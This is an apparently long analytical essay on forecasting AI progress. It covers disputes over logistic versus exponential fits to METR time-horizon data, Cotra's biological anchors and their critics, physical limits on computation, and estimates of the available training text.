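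Much of this disagreement probably comes from the choice of scale. METR minimises squared errors in the logarithm of the horizon, while Ge and colleagues minimised squared errors in the horizon itself. Suppose a curve predicts 1 minute for an old model that scored 2 minutes, and 100 minutes for a new model that scored 120. In minutes, the squared errors are 1 and 400, so the fit depends almost entirely on the new model. In natural logarithms, they are 0.48 and 0.03, so the old model has more influence on the fit. Giving recent models more weight is defensible because any bend would appear there first, but a handful of noisy scores can then determine the ceiling.

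Human working time is also an uneven measure of difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that difficulty hardly changes between about 2 and 30 minutes and rises almost steadily elsewhere. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Part of the growth that METR recorded as models moved through the 2-to-30-minute range was an effect of the scale, and each doubling beyond 30 minutes represents more progress than a doubling within that range.

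Ge and colleagues also compared the errors of the competing curves, but they fitted and tested the curves on the same horizons, which favours the more flexible curve. A logistic curve with an extremely high ceiling is practically an exponential, so on any given scale the best logistic fit to known data can never be worse than the best exponential fit, even if growth is truly exponential. METR's curve was also at a disadvantage because METR had not chosen it to minimise errors in minutes. Ge and colleagues concede that their models have more parameters and that the comparison is not fair.

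Growth rates are a more serious problem for a single logistic curve. By the inflection point, growth should have slowed to half its starting rate. In METR's revised series, it had sped up from about 3x to about 10x a year, so doublings came roughly twice as fast.

### The implied ceiling and what happened next

A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, here 6 June 2025, so doubling the fitted value for that date gives the ceiling. METR's scores from around then, collected in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), were 92 minutes for OpenAI's o3, released that April, and 110 minutes for xAI's Grok 4, released that July. If the fitted curve passes between them at about 100 minutes, the ceiling is about 200 minutes, or 3.3 hours. This is approximate, because a fitted curve can run above or below nearby points.

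Models passed that level almost immediately. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a horizon of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, the leading model in January 2026, so that model was probably above the implied ceiling before the logistic fit appeared. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February, scored about 12 hours. In May, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its running list of results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, with a horizon of at least 16 hours.

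Scores this high are very uncertain. METR treats anything above 16 hours as unreliable, and none of its tasks is longer than 30 hours. The table lists METR's main estimates of how much Opus 4.6's score could change. Where METR gives an adjustment as a percentage, the table shows that percentage of 12 hours.

| Estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Published score | 12 hours (95% interval 5.3 to 66) |
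| Private tasks only | 7.2 hours |
| Other reasonable success curves | as low as 7.8 hours |
| Task lengths capped at 8 hours | 10.2 to 10.8 hours |
| Correction for errors in task lengths | about 8.4 hours (could be 4.8 to 12) |
| *Ceiling implied by the logistic fit* | *about 3.3 hours* |

The row for success curves reflects a quirk of METR's formula. Opus 4.6 occasionally fails very short tasks, and these failures make the fitted curve shallower, which extends it towards longer tasks. When METR's analyst counted every attempt at a task under 15 minutes as a success, the horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change improved the model's results. The drop on private tasks is almost entirely due to a few public research-engineering tasks, on which Opus 4.6 did far better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those public tasks.

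Each of these estimates is well above 3.3 hours. Counting only private tasks and then applying the largest possible correction for errors in task lengths could lower the estimate to 2.9 hours. But corrections like these would also lower some of the earlier scores, and therefore the implied ceiling.

An error that affects all task lengths equally doesn't change the comparison, because it multiplies the scores and the ceiling by the same factor. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's working times would shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The growth rate is therefore much better established than the horizon of any one model. However, METR may have recruited stronger people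 to time the harder tasks, an untested bias that could change the estimated growth rate.

People who extrapolated the exponential did better, but they also missed. In January 2026 Cotra expected the longest horizon at the end of the year to be about 24 hours, with a 20% chance that it would be under 15 hours. Within two months she judged her forecasts for software engineering "much too conservative".

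### A model with two S-curves

Ge and colleagues' second model explains the speed-up better. It treats AI capability as the product of base ability and reasoning ability, each with its own S-curve. They put the inflection point for base ability at 21 November 2024, soon after OpenAI released o1-preview, the first reasoning model, which works through a problem in written steps before answering. They put the inflection point for reasoning ability at 6 June 2026.

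They also prove a theorem about any number of such components, with equally steep S-curves and evenly spaced midpoints. Suppose there are two components, and each triples capability every year early on. Capability grows 9x a year at first, 3x a year once the first component has levelled off, and not at all once both have. The theorem bounds total capability at each stage. When the last component reaches its midpoint, the total is at least a quarter of its ceiling, so at most a fourfold gain remains.

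The mathematics is sound, but the conclusion follows from assuming a fixed list of components. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that their model will plateau unless there is a breakthrough on the scale of reasoning, and they leave it to other experts to judge how likely one is. They also note that the multiplication is an unproven assumption. They say they aim to show that exponential forecasts are fragile, and they do not offer a rigorous forecast of their own. In the theorem's simplified version, the percentage growth rate can only fall, so that version alone does not explain why time horizons grew faster after 2024.

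The two-part model and METR's exponential give similar projections until about 3 July 2026 and then separate, so newer results can help decide between them. In November 2026 METR published an update with much longer tasks, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Some capabilities are still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising MIT Technology Review's coverage. Earlier that month METR reported that Anthropic's benchmark index had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, as quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). Neither result looks like the start of a plateau.

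The evidence is weaker for work that a computer cannot check. For its November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* finds, in OpenAI's data on its own research work, that the length of task the company's AI completes 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than in extrapolations of METR's chart. Different kinds of ability may follow separate curves, and a forecaster would then need to estimate a ceiling for each.

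In the version of their paper for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, Ge and colleagues repeat the claim that the inflection point has passed and add a call for more rigorous ways to evaluate AI forecasts.

### Comparing curves on unseen data

One such method is to fit each curve to the early data only and see how well it predicts the rest. Extra parameters then help only if they improve the prediction. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) applied this test to eight curves, ranging from a straight line to a hyperbola that shoots up to infinity at a finite date. The data came from four measures of capability:

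- the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score
- the logarithm of METR's time horizon
- an index of mathematics benchmarks
- an index built from WeirdML V2, a test in which models get five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools.

Epoch AI fitted all eight curves to the models in METR's series released up to January 2024, then measured the curves' errors on models released in the following six months. It repeated this process, adding one model to the fitting data each time, until it reached the end of the series.

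For the first three measures, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models made a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the rest. For WeirdML V2, a single straight line predicted best. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not aimed their recent training at such restricted conditions, but notes that the series has only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

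Ge and colleagues agree with Epoch AI that reasoning models changed the trend in late 2024, but they disagree about what comes next. Epoch AI's line for reasoning models continues indefinitely, while Ge and colleagues' curve bends in mid-2026. Epoch AI's comparison cannot rule out a ceiling, because none of the eight curves it compared levels off. It does count against the claim that a single logistic curve had passed its midpoint by June 2025.

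The test also benefited from hindsight, because Epoch AI chose its candidate curves in 2026, when reasoning models were already well known. A forecaster in mid-2024 would have had no reason to draw a separate line for a kind of model that did not yet exist. Several of the accelerating curves predicted almost as well as the pair of lines, so Epoch AI does not claim to know the precise growth rate. The three measures on which progress sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where answers can be checked automatically, making it easy to train a model by rewarding correct ones.

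*METR Time Horizons* predicts that the faster growth will end in 2026 or 2027, because developers won't be able to keep expanding this kind of training, known as reinforcement learning, as quickly. While reinforcement learning uses little of a developer's compute, the developer can expand it much faster than total compute. Once it takes up a sizable share, it can grow only about as fast as the total. Progress would then return to something closer to its earlier pace. On a chart, this would look like the start of a plateau, and a logistic fit might well show a ceiling even though progress had only slowed.

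### Ceilings fitted to benchmark scores

Benchmark scores ought to suit logistic curves better, because they cannot go above 100%. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) fitted a logistic curve, a straight line and a Gompertz curve to the best score to date on each of five benchmarks. A Gompertz curve is an S-curve that reaches its inflection point at about 37% of its ceiling, earlier than a logistic curve does. The paper compared the fits using the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which falls as the fit improves and rises with each extra parameter, so lower values are better.

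| Benchmark | Subject | Data points | Best curve | Fitted ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | exam questions in many subjects | 7 | logistic | 94% |
| GSM8K | school arithmetic | 10 | straight line | none |
| MATH | competition mathematics | 9 | straight line | none |
| HumanEval | short programming tasks | 10 | Gompertz | 104% |
| GPQA Diamond | advanced science questions | 8 | logistic | 92% |

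A ceiling of 104% is impossible, and both straight lines would also eventually pass 100%. The 94% ceiling for MMLU comes from fitting a four-parameter curve to seven points. The curve's AIC is 25.9 and a straight line's is 27.0, a difference too small to clearly favour either. The S-curve is clearly better only for GPQA Diamond, where its AIC is 16.7 and the straight line's is 29.6. Krakauer calls conclusions from such small samples provisional.

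Even a ceiling estimated precisely at 92% might come from errors in the test's answer key rather than a limit on the models. Curve fitting cannot distinguish these causes, so someone would have to check the questions that the best models still fail.

### The duration rule

Alexander mocks the Wharton fit and official forecasts of solar power and birth rates as cases of experts predicting a bend too early. His list contains only failures, so it does not show how often such predictions come true. He also proposes Lindy's law as a default for trends that nobody understands, which means expecting a trend to continue for about as long as it has already lasted.

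He dates the current era of AI progress from 2019, which made it seven years old in 2026, and puts the chance that it ends within two more years at 22%. This follows if an observer is equally likely to come across a trend at any point in its life, so that the fraction already past is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. To end within two years, the trend must last less than nine years in total, so more than 7/9 of its life must already be over. The chance of that is 1 − 7/9 = 2/9, or about 22%.

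This is a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 1, which gives a median remaining life of seven years but an infinite average. Alexander assumes a Pareto distribution but admits that he does not know what it would mean for AI. He states the rule in terms of the average, and an average of seven more years requires an exponent of 2. The chance of an end within two years is then 1 − (7/9)², or about 40%.

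Passenger aircraft speed climbed from 1930 to 1960. In 1937 the rule would have given a median end date of 1944 for this trend, which was 16 years too early. In 1958 it would have given only a 7% chance that the trend would end within two years, which it did. For any trend, the median is too early if people apply the rule in the first half of the trend's life and too late if they apply it in the second half. The rule is right on average only if people are equally likely to apply it at any point in the trend. This is probably not the case with AI, since interest surged after progress had become fast.

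The starting date is another weak point. Alexander's rule estimates when a trend will change shape from the time since its last change. According to Epoch AI's analysis, the last change was a speed-up that came with the first reasoning models in September 2024. The faster trend was two years old in September 2026, so the same formula gives a 50% chance of another change within the next two years, though that change could be a further speed-up.

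Alexander would use the rule only as a last resort. He thinks the best forecast comes from understanding the process. In an epidemic, for example, the number of people left to infect sets the limit. For AI, forecasters know quite a lot about the supply of chips and data but little about why larger models keep getting better. He argues that anyone who predicts an early halt should either model those causes or explain why the rule does not apply.

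The rule also estimates only how long a trend will last, and the ceiling depends on the growth rate too. If METR's trend lasts another seven years from Opus 4.6's horizon of 12 hours, the original rate of doubling every seven months would bring the horizon to about 49,000 hours, or 25 years of full-time work. Growth of 10x a year would bring it to 60,000 years of full-time work.

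## Estimating limits from brains, evolution and physics

Forecasters can use evidence from outside AI to estimate its limits before its own trends level off. The human brain proves that a physical system can do human-level intellectual work, so its computing rate suggests how much compute is enough. The laws of physics set an upper bound on how much compute is possible.

Estimates from the brain are older than modern AI. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec used the brain's operations per second to predict human-level AI in 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040, according to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg each used a similar calculation in about 2000 to predict it for the late 2020s. Matching the brain's speed turned out to be easier than matching its abilities. One Nvidia H100 chip, first sold in 2022, performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second,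 a common central estimate for the brain, but it can do nothing useful without a trained model.

### Cotra's calculation

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) estimated the compute needed to train transformative AI (TAI) with the algorithms of 2020. TAI is roughly a model whose copies would together change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

The result is an amount of compute she thought would be sufficient for such work, not a capability ceiling. A model trained with ten times as much compute would presumably be better still, and the calculation does not show where improvement would stop.

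For most of her anchors, the formula is

training compute = F × H × n

F is the compute the model uses per subjective second, which is the time the model needs to take in as much as a person does in one second. H is the effective horizon, the number of subjective seconds of experience needed to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse. n is the number of stretches of this length that training requires.

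Cotra estimated that the brain performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and assumed a machine would need ten times as much, so F is 10¹⁶. Judging by the networks of the time, a model running at this rate would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, close to the number of synapses in a brain. Her scaling rule, n = 1,700 × P^0.8, where P is the number of parameters, gives about 6.5 × 10¹⁴ stretches. If each lasts a year, or 3.2 × 10⁷ seconds, training takes about 2 × 10³⁸ FLOP. She used ranges for every input, so her published medians differ somewhat from this hand calculation.

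The horizon was her largest source of uncertainty, and she considered anything from one second to several years plausible. A model that answers customer calls gets useful feedback within minutes, and much of what it has to learn is ordinary English, where every word provides feedback. But she expected that a transformative model would have to learn new skills as efficiently as people do. Natural selection gave animals that ability over many generations, each lasting months or years, so training might need equally long episodes. She also listed reasons why shorter episodes might be enough, including that people can reward a promising step without waiting for the final outcome and that skills learned on short tasks may carry over to long ones.

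### The six anchors

The table gives the medians and weights from Cotra's report. Each weight is the probability she assigned to that anchor being the right guide.

| Anchor | Quantity behind it | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation in one brain from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Brain-sized network, 1 second to 17 minutes per stretch | 10³¹ | 20% |
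| Genome | Brain-speed model with one parameter per byte of the human genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Brain-sized network, 17 minutes to 12 days per stretch | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | Brain-sized network, 12 days to 32 years per stretch | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | Computation in all animal nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
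| None of these | More than the evolution anchor | not estimated | 10% |

Secondary accounts sometimes give other numbers. Epoch AI, in its summary of the report, swaps the weights for the short and long horizons.

The lifetime anchor starts from 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for a billion seconds, or 10²⁴ FLOP. Cotra multiplied this by about 1,000, partly because machine learning needs far more examples than people do. GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, was trained on the equivalent of about 100 human lifetimes of text and was still much less useful than a person for almost any job. She then ruled out amounts of compute that companies had already used and gave less probability to amounts they could easily have afforded, because a company that could have built transformative AI for a few million dollars would probably have done so. This raised the median from 10²⁷ to 10²⁸ FLOP.

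For the genome anchor, Cotra noted that evolution searched among genomes of about 750 million bytes rather than adjusting each synapse separately. If developers could search in the same compact way, they would need far less training data than for a network with 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters. She doubted that they could, because a mouse's genome is about as long as a human's. By the same logic, a few million dollars should have bought a model that learns unfamiliar video games as quickly as a person, but no such model existed in 2020.

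The evolution anchor multiplies three rough guesses. Nervous systems have existed for about 10¹⁶ seconds. Cotra assumed that about 10²¹ of our ancestors and their relatives were alive at any moment, and that a typical one had the nervous system of a nematode worm, which performs about 10⁴ FLOP per second. The product is 10⁴¹ FLOP. She thought this was very likely enough, since machine learning had already been far more efficient than evolution. Training AlphaStar, a 2019 program that plays the video game StarCraft at a professional level, took less compute than she attributes to one second of evolution.

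Cotra stresses that the weights are personal judgements. She gave an 80% chance that the long-horizon network, or one needing less compute, would work, but could see how someone else might say one third.

### Why 2050 now looks late

Cotra converted the compute requirement into a date by assuming that better algorithms would halve the compute needed for a given result every two to three years, that the price of compute would halve every 2.5 years, and that spending on the largest training run would rise quickly until 2025 and then double every two years. Epoch AI reports that this gave a median date of 2052 for transformative AI, which Cotra rounded to 2050, and about an 8% chance of it arriving before 2030.

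By 2022 Cotra had moved her own median to 2040. Scott Alexander's 2026 retrospective, Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, attributes the error in the original date mainly to the assumed growth rates. It draws on a 2025 report card by John Crox, which compared Epoch AI's measurements with a successor to Cotra's model built by the researcher Tom Davidson. In Alexander's account, the two models assumed that effective compute would grow 3.6x a year, but it grew 10.7x.

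He estimates the gap between the AI of 2020 and human-level AI at about twelve orders of magnitude. Under the crossing rule, the gap would close in 12/log₁₀(3.6), or about 22 years, at the assumed rate (2042), and in 12/log₁₀(10.7), or about 12 years, at the measured rate (2032).

But 2042 is a decade earlier than Cotra's median, so growth of 3.6x a year cannot fully explain her forecast. Her assumptions for the years after 2025 imply only about 2.5x a year, and at that rate twelve orders of magnitude take 30 years, which leads to 2050. Crox's original comparison also gives about 2.5x for Davidson's model, against a measured 12x. Alexander's essay also uses 3.6x for the measured growth in physical compute, so he may have mixed up two entries in a table, although 3.6x could also describe the faster growth Cotra expected before 2025. The assumed rate was therefore probably further from the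 actual rate than the retrospective suggests.

The next table applies both rates to each anchor. It starts from GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, so its training took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP.

| Anchor | Years after 2020 at 2.5x a year | Years after 2020 at 10.7x a year |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 11 | 4 |
| Short horizon | 19 | 7 |
| Genome | 25 | 10 |
| Medium horizon | 28 | 11 |
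| Long horizon | 36 | 14 |
| Evolution | 44 | 17 |

The choice of anchor moves the date by 33 years at the slower rate and by 13 at the faster rate. At the faster rate, a developer would reach even the evolution anchor in 2037, but that date shouldn't be taken literally, because growth of 10.7x a year requires spending to keep multiplying. The lifetime anchor has already been partly tested. The largest training runs passed 10²⁶ FLOP by 2025, and if algorithms improved 3x a year from 2020, such a run was equivalent to about 2.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. That is above the anchor's median, but no economic change on the scale of the industrial revolution followed.

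Alexander also reports that Davidson's model gives a date of 2030 once Crox corrects its growth rates. In Crox's calculation, the growth rates alone moved the date from about 2040 to late 2034. The rest of the change came from a separate judgement that the AI systems of 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, which lowers the estimate of the compute needed for full automation. The wrong growth rates therefore explain much of the error, but the compute estimate may also have been too high.

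### How fast algorithms improve

Most of the error in the growth rate came from algorithms. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains how researchers measure improvements in algorithms and chips on the same scale. If a new technique reaches the same capability with half the training compute, its efficiency gain is 2, and a 10²⁵ FLOP training run that uses it counts as 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP of effective compute.

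Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on this input than on any other. Her main source was a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who retrained six image-recognition networks dating from 2012 to 2019 and measured how much compute each needed to match AlexNet, the leading network of 2012. The newest needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet. Across all six, the compute needed tended to halve every 16 months, an improvement of about 1.7x a year.

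She then adjusted this downwards because researchers had been able to work directly on a narrow, well-defined benchmark, whereas nobody could yet measure progress on a transformative model, which might also need separate advances in vision, language and movement. Her final assumption was equivalent to about 1.3x a year, but the measured rate in the retrospective is 3x. On a logarithmic scale, roughly 30% of that error came from her adjustment and 70% from the study. If she had used 3x and changed nothing else, effective compute would have grown about 5.8x a year, and the 30-year wait would have fallen to about 16 years.

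Alexander's explanation is that matching AlexNet had become an easy task, with most of the large efficiency gains already made, while algorithms improve much faster on difficult tasks. That is probably part of the answer, but Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu estimated in 2022 that efficiency in image recognition itself doubled about every nine months, or 2.5x a year. Even for image recognition, six data points from one benchmark were a weak basis for a rate that Cotra would compound over decades.

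Estimates for language models now agree fairly well. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three of them:

- Epoch AI found that the compute required for a given performance halves about every 8 months.
- Gundlach and colleagues estimated a gain of about 3x a year from the prices of open models, which is a halving every 7½ months.
- Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed about 4x a year, a halving every 6 months.

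MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates a much higher gain, of 16x to 60x a year between 2023 and 2025. It tracks the models that reached each capability level with the least training compute so far, and includes improvements in post-training. This measures how quickly the training compute needed to repeat an achievement falls. Repeating an achievement is easier than being first, because the later developer knows the goal is reachable and can often learn from the earlier model's answers. The catch-up rate is therefore a poor guide to how fast the most capable models improve. Replacing 1.3x with 60x in Cotra's model would probably produce an error in the opposite direction.

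### The dispute over the method

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the risks of AI, rejected the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). He argued that brains and machines use computation so differently that knowing how much one uses is little help in estimating how much the other needs. He pointed out that the brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would conclude from this that human-level AI should arrive once computers can draw 20 watts.

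Cotra's own framework illustrates the problem. By her brain-size comparison, the AI models of 2020 should have been much less capable than mice and only somewhat more capable than bees, which she thought was not obviously wrong. Yet GPT-3 could write a passable news article but could not land on a moving flower, which a bee can do. If the same amount of computation produces such different abilities, it is hard to say what "as capable as a bee" or "as capable as a person" means.

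Yudkowsky also thought the method would keep producing comfortably distant dates. Astral Codex Ten's 2022 review, *Biological Anchors*, paraphrases him as saying that somebody will still publish a biological estimate of 30 years when only two years remain. Past forecasts have varied more than this suggests. Moravec's two were 22 and 41 years ahead, and if human-level AI arrives in the late 2020s, Kurzweil and Legg will have forecast it more accurately than Cotra with a much cruder method.

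*Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* argues that most of Yudkowsky's critique targets assumptions the report explicitly does not make about how developers will build transformative AI. Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the foundation that employed Cotra, makes a related point in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. Training one enormous model with existing methods is a brute-force approach, so if it would work by some date, a cleverer approach might work earlier. He therefore treats that date as a soft upper bound. Events since 2020 are compatible with that reading, but the report also published a median and a probability for each year, and most people remembered those instead.

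According to Alexander's summary, the pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist argued that the elaborate model mostly restated one assumption, that computing would keep getting cheaper as it had under Moore's law. With enough decades of cheaper chips, developers could afford the compute for almost any anchor. He added in passing that Cotra had based the rate of algorithmic progress on a single paper and had spent her time on the wrong inputs. He picked the wrong parameter for his main argument but was right that one or two parameters determined the answer. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, had also expected algorithms to improve faster than Cotra assumed. He criticised her for treating that rate and the price trend as fixed numbers, which made the range of dates too narrow.

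Alexander defends much of the report. Cotra expected progress to come mainly from much larger training runs, forecast the growth in spending fairly well, and avoided the common assumption that AI would soon stall. He considers the odder anchors harmless because the extremes cancel out, and reports that the forecast would hardly change if only the medium-horizon network remained.

The weights support him on the median. The three anchors with the lowest compute estimates have a combined weight of 35%, as do the long-horizon and evolution anchors together with "none of these", so the midpoint falls within the medium-horizon anchor. The other anchors still matter because they determine how much probability the model gives to very early and very late dates, and somebody deciding whether to prepare for AI in 2030 needs the early end of the range more than its midpoint.

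A critic of the retrospective objected to averaging Cotra's anchors. Averaging helps when several methods measure the same quantity with independent errors, as several surveys of one population do, but the anchors are rival theories, and at most one of them can be right. The critic also argued that if the process that generated the anchors could produce an estimate that depends mainly on the number of worms in the ancient oceans, the less peculiar estimates are suspect too. Few governments would rely on an economist's growth forecast that gave 10% to an alien landing and 10% to the end of the world, even if the average looked sensible.

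This goes a little too far, since Cotra gave reasons for each anchor and included the evolution anchor as a generous estimate for sceptics. But it does undermine the suggestion that the median came out well because the anchors were sound. Nobody has yet observed how much compute transformative AI takes, so nobody can check that half of the forecast.

The two sides also disagree about reasoning models, which work longer on each answer. Yudkowsky had predicted that a new approach would upset calculations based on the old one. Alexander considers the switch to reasoning models a small bend in the trend, while his critic thinks it is exactly the sort of change Yudkowsky meant. The critic argues that capability kept rising even though GPT-5 probably used less than ten times the training compute of GPT-4, whereas earlier generations had each used about 100 times as much as the one before.

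Alexander may also be wrong to rule out the short-horizon anchor. He argues that AI systems can already do tasks that take people hours and are still not transformative. But that describes METR's time horizon, which is the length of task that the finished system can complete. Cotra's horizon is the length of experience that training requires for useful feedback. Developers train language models largely on predicting the next token, which has about the shortest horizon possible, and these models now complete tasks that take people many hours. That looks more like evidence for Cotra's suggestion that skills learned on short tasks carry over to long ones, which would make the anchors that require less compute more plausible.

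### What physics allows

Physical limits do not depend on any guess about how minds work. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information must release at least kT ln 2 of energy as heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At room temperature this is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so one joule can erase at most about 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits.

Practical chips will run into other limits long before that. In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, Anson Ho, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu (2023) estimated how efficient CMOS processors, the standard kind built from pairs of silicon transistors, could become. They added up the energy a chip loses in switching its transistors, charging the wires between them and leakage, and arrived at a maximum of about 4.7 × 10¹⁵ four-bit operations per joule. That is roughly 200 times the efficiency of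 processors at the time. If efficiency improved by 40% a year, chips would reach the limit in about 16 years.

At this limit, each operation would still use as much energy as erasing about 74,000 bits at Landauer's minimum. Some of that difference is unavoidable in ordinary logic, since even a simple multiplication discards many intermediate bits, but another kind of hardware could reduce the rest. Landauer's limit applies only to erasure, so a reversible computer, which keeps enough information to run each step backwards, could in principle use even less energy, though nobody has built a practical one.

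At the CMOS limit, a data centre that draws one gigawatt for 100 days, or 8.6 × 10¹⁵ joules, could perform about 4 × 10³¹ operations. That is enough for Cotra's short-horizon anchor but only about 1/700 of what the medium-horizon anchor requires. The evolution anchor requires 10⁴¹ operations, which would take about four years on a computer that captured all the sunlight reaching Earth and ran at the CMOS limit.

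This might seem to put a firm ceiling on what AI could achieve with a one-gigawatt data centre. But Cotra stated her requirements for the algorithms of 2020, and six years of improvement at 3x a year multiply effective compute by 729. That is enough to close the gap to the medium-horizon anchor without a single extra operation. (The comparison is generous to the hardware, because four-bit operations are less precise than those that developers used for most training up to 2025.)

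Tom Davidson, who built the successor to Cotra's model, addressed the wider question in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, written for the research group Forethought in 2025. He considered software separately from chip technology and chip production. This separation is useful because physics is informative about chips and energy but very little help with software, since no known law gives the minimum computation needed to learn a language or discover a drug.

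Human learning suggests how much more efficient AI software could become. Cotra estimates that a person reaches adult competence after about 10²⁴ FLOP. The largest AI training runs of 2025 used more than 100 times as much and still produced systems that were worse than people at many kinds of work, so learning with at least 100 times less compute seems possible. Evolution gives babies a head start, for instance in recognising faces and learning languages, so a machine that started from nothing might not match them. But there is no reason to think that the brain is the most efficient learner possible.

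Physical bounds are reliable because they hold for every design that meets their conditions, including designs nobody has thought of. That generality also makes them loose, because they leave out other constraints that might stop progress sooner, such as money, data or the difficulty of the problem. Even a tight limit on computation would leave the capability ceiling unknown.

### Birds and aircraft

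Cotra looked to the brain to forecast AI, much as an engineer in 1890 could have looked to a bird to forecast aircraft. Measuring the power of a pigeon's flight muscles per kilogram of body weight would have proved that heavier-than-air flight was possible and given a rough idea of how much engine power would be enough.

The pigeon would have been no guide to the limits of aircraft. A common swift holds the record for the fastest level flight by a bird, at about 112 km/h, and the SR-71 flew more than 30 times as fast. The heaviest birds known to have flown weighed less than 100 kilograms, while the largest cargo aircraft have taken off at over 600 tonnes. Aircraft surpassed birds in speed and weight partly because engineers did not copy how birds fly. A bird's wings provide both lift and thrust, and engineers made much faster progress once they used separate parts for each.

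Birds still outperform aircraft on other measures. In 2022 a young bar-tailed godwit weighing less than a kilogram flew about 13,500 km from Alaska to Tasmania without landing, on fat from food it had found itself. Cotra cites a brief comparison of natural and human designs by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who found that human products typically use 10 to 1,000 times as much energy as their natural counterparts and cost 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to manufacture. Cotra used figures like these to argue that AI would need more compute than the brain. A less efficient design can still have higher maximum performance, as with aircraft that fly 30 times as fast as any bird.

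AI systems could use far more energy than a brain and still exceed human ability, as chess programs did, but comparing them with brains does not show how far they could exceed it. Similarly, even a perfect study of birds would have missed the drag that limits passenger jets and the airframe heating that limits faster aircraft, because no bird flies fast enough to meet either.

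## Estimating how much training data exists

In December 2024, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever told a machine-learning conference in Vancouver that data is the fossil fuel of AI. Computing power keeps growing, he argued, but there is only one internet. According to Low (2024), he also thought existing data could still take AI further, but that the shortage would eventually force developers to train models differently. Six months earlier, PBS's *AI gold rush for chatbot training data* (2024) had quoted Tamay Besiroglu, a co-author of the main estimate of the data stock, comparing the search for text to a "literal gold rush".

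Training does not use up text the way burning uses up oil, but The Decoder suggests that Sutskever was probably more concerned with the knowledge in the data, which copying does not increase. A second copy of Wikipedia, for example, adds no new facts. The comparison also fits because AI developers inherited their data. People wrote the web over decades for their own reasons, and developers got all of it at once, much as people in the nineteenth century got their coal.

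"Peak data", another of Sutskever's phrases, is a weaker analogy. Peak oil is the point when yearly oil production is highest and begins to fall, but people write more online every year. The supply of text falls short only because demand grows much faster.

### Resources and reserves

Geologists' distinction between resources and reserves is more useful here than the word "fuel". Roughly, a resource is all the oil or ore in the ground, and a reserve is the part that companies could extract at today's prices with today's techniques. Reserves can therefore grow without new discoveries. At the end of 2002 the *Oil & Gas Journal* began counting Alberta's oil sands, which people had known about for more than a century, and Canada's listed reserves rose from about 5 billion to 180 billion barrels.

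The table applies the distinction to text, using estimates by Villalobos and colleagues. A quadrillion is 1,000 trillion.

| Text | Tokens | Mining equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Everything online, including closed platforms and private messages | about 3 quadrillion | resource |
| Pages that search engines index | about 510 trillion | accessible part of the resource |
| Indexed text that passes a quality filter | 50 to 200 trillion | reserve |
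| The same text, counting useful repetition | about 300 trillion | reserve with a better extraction technique |

Private messages belong to the resource but not to the reserve, because much of this text is encrypted and Villalobos and colleagues consider training on it a grave violation of privacy that would probably lead to lawsuits. Licensed text, such as a newspaper's archive, enters the reserve once a developer agrees to pay for it. AI companies have so far spent far less on data than on computing. If text became the scarcer input, Villalobos and colleagues would expect this balance to reverse, and some text that is too expensive today would become worth buying.

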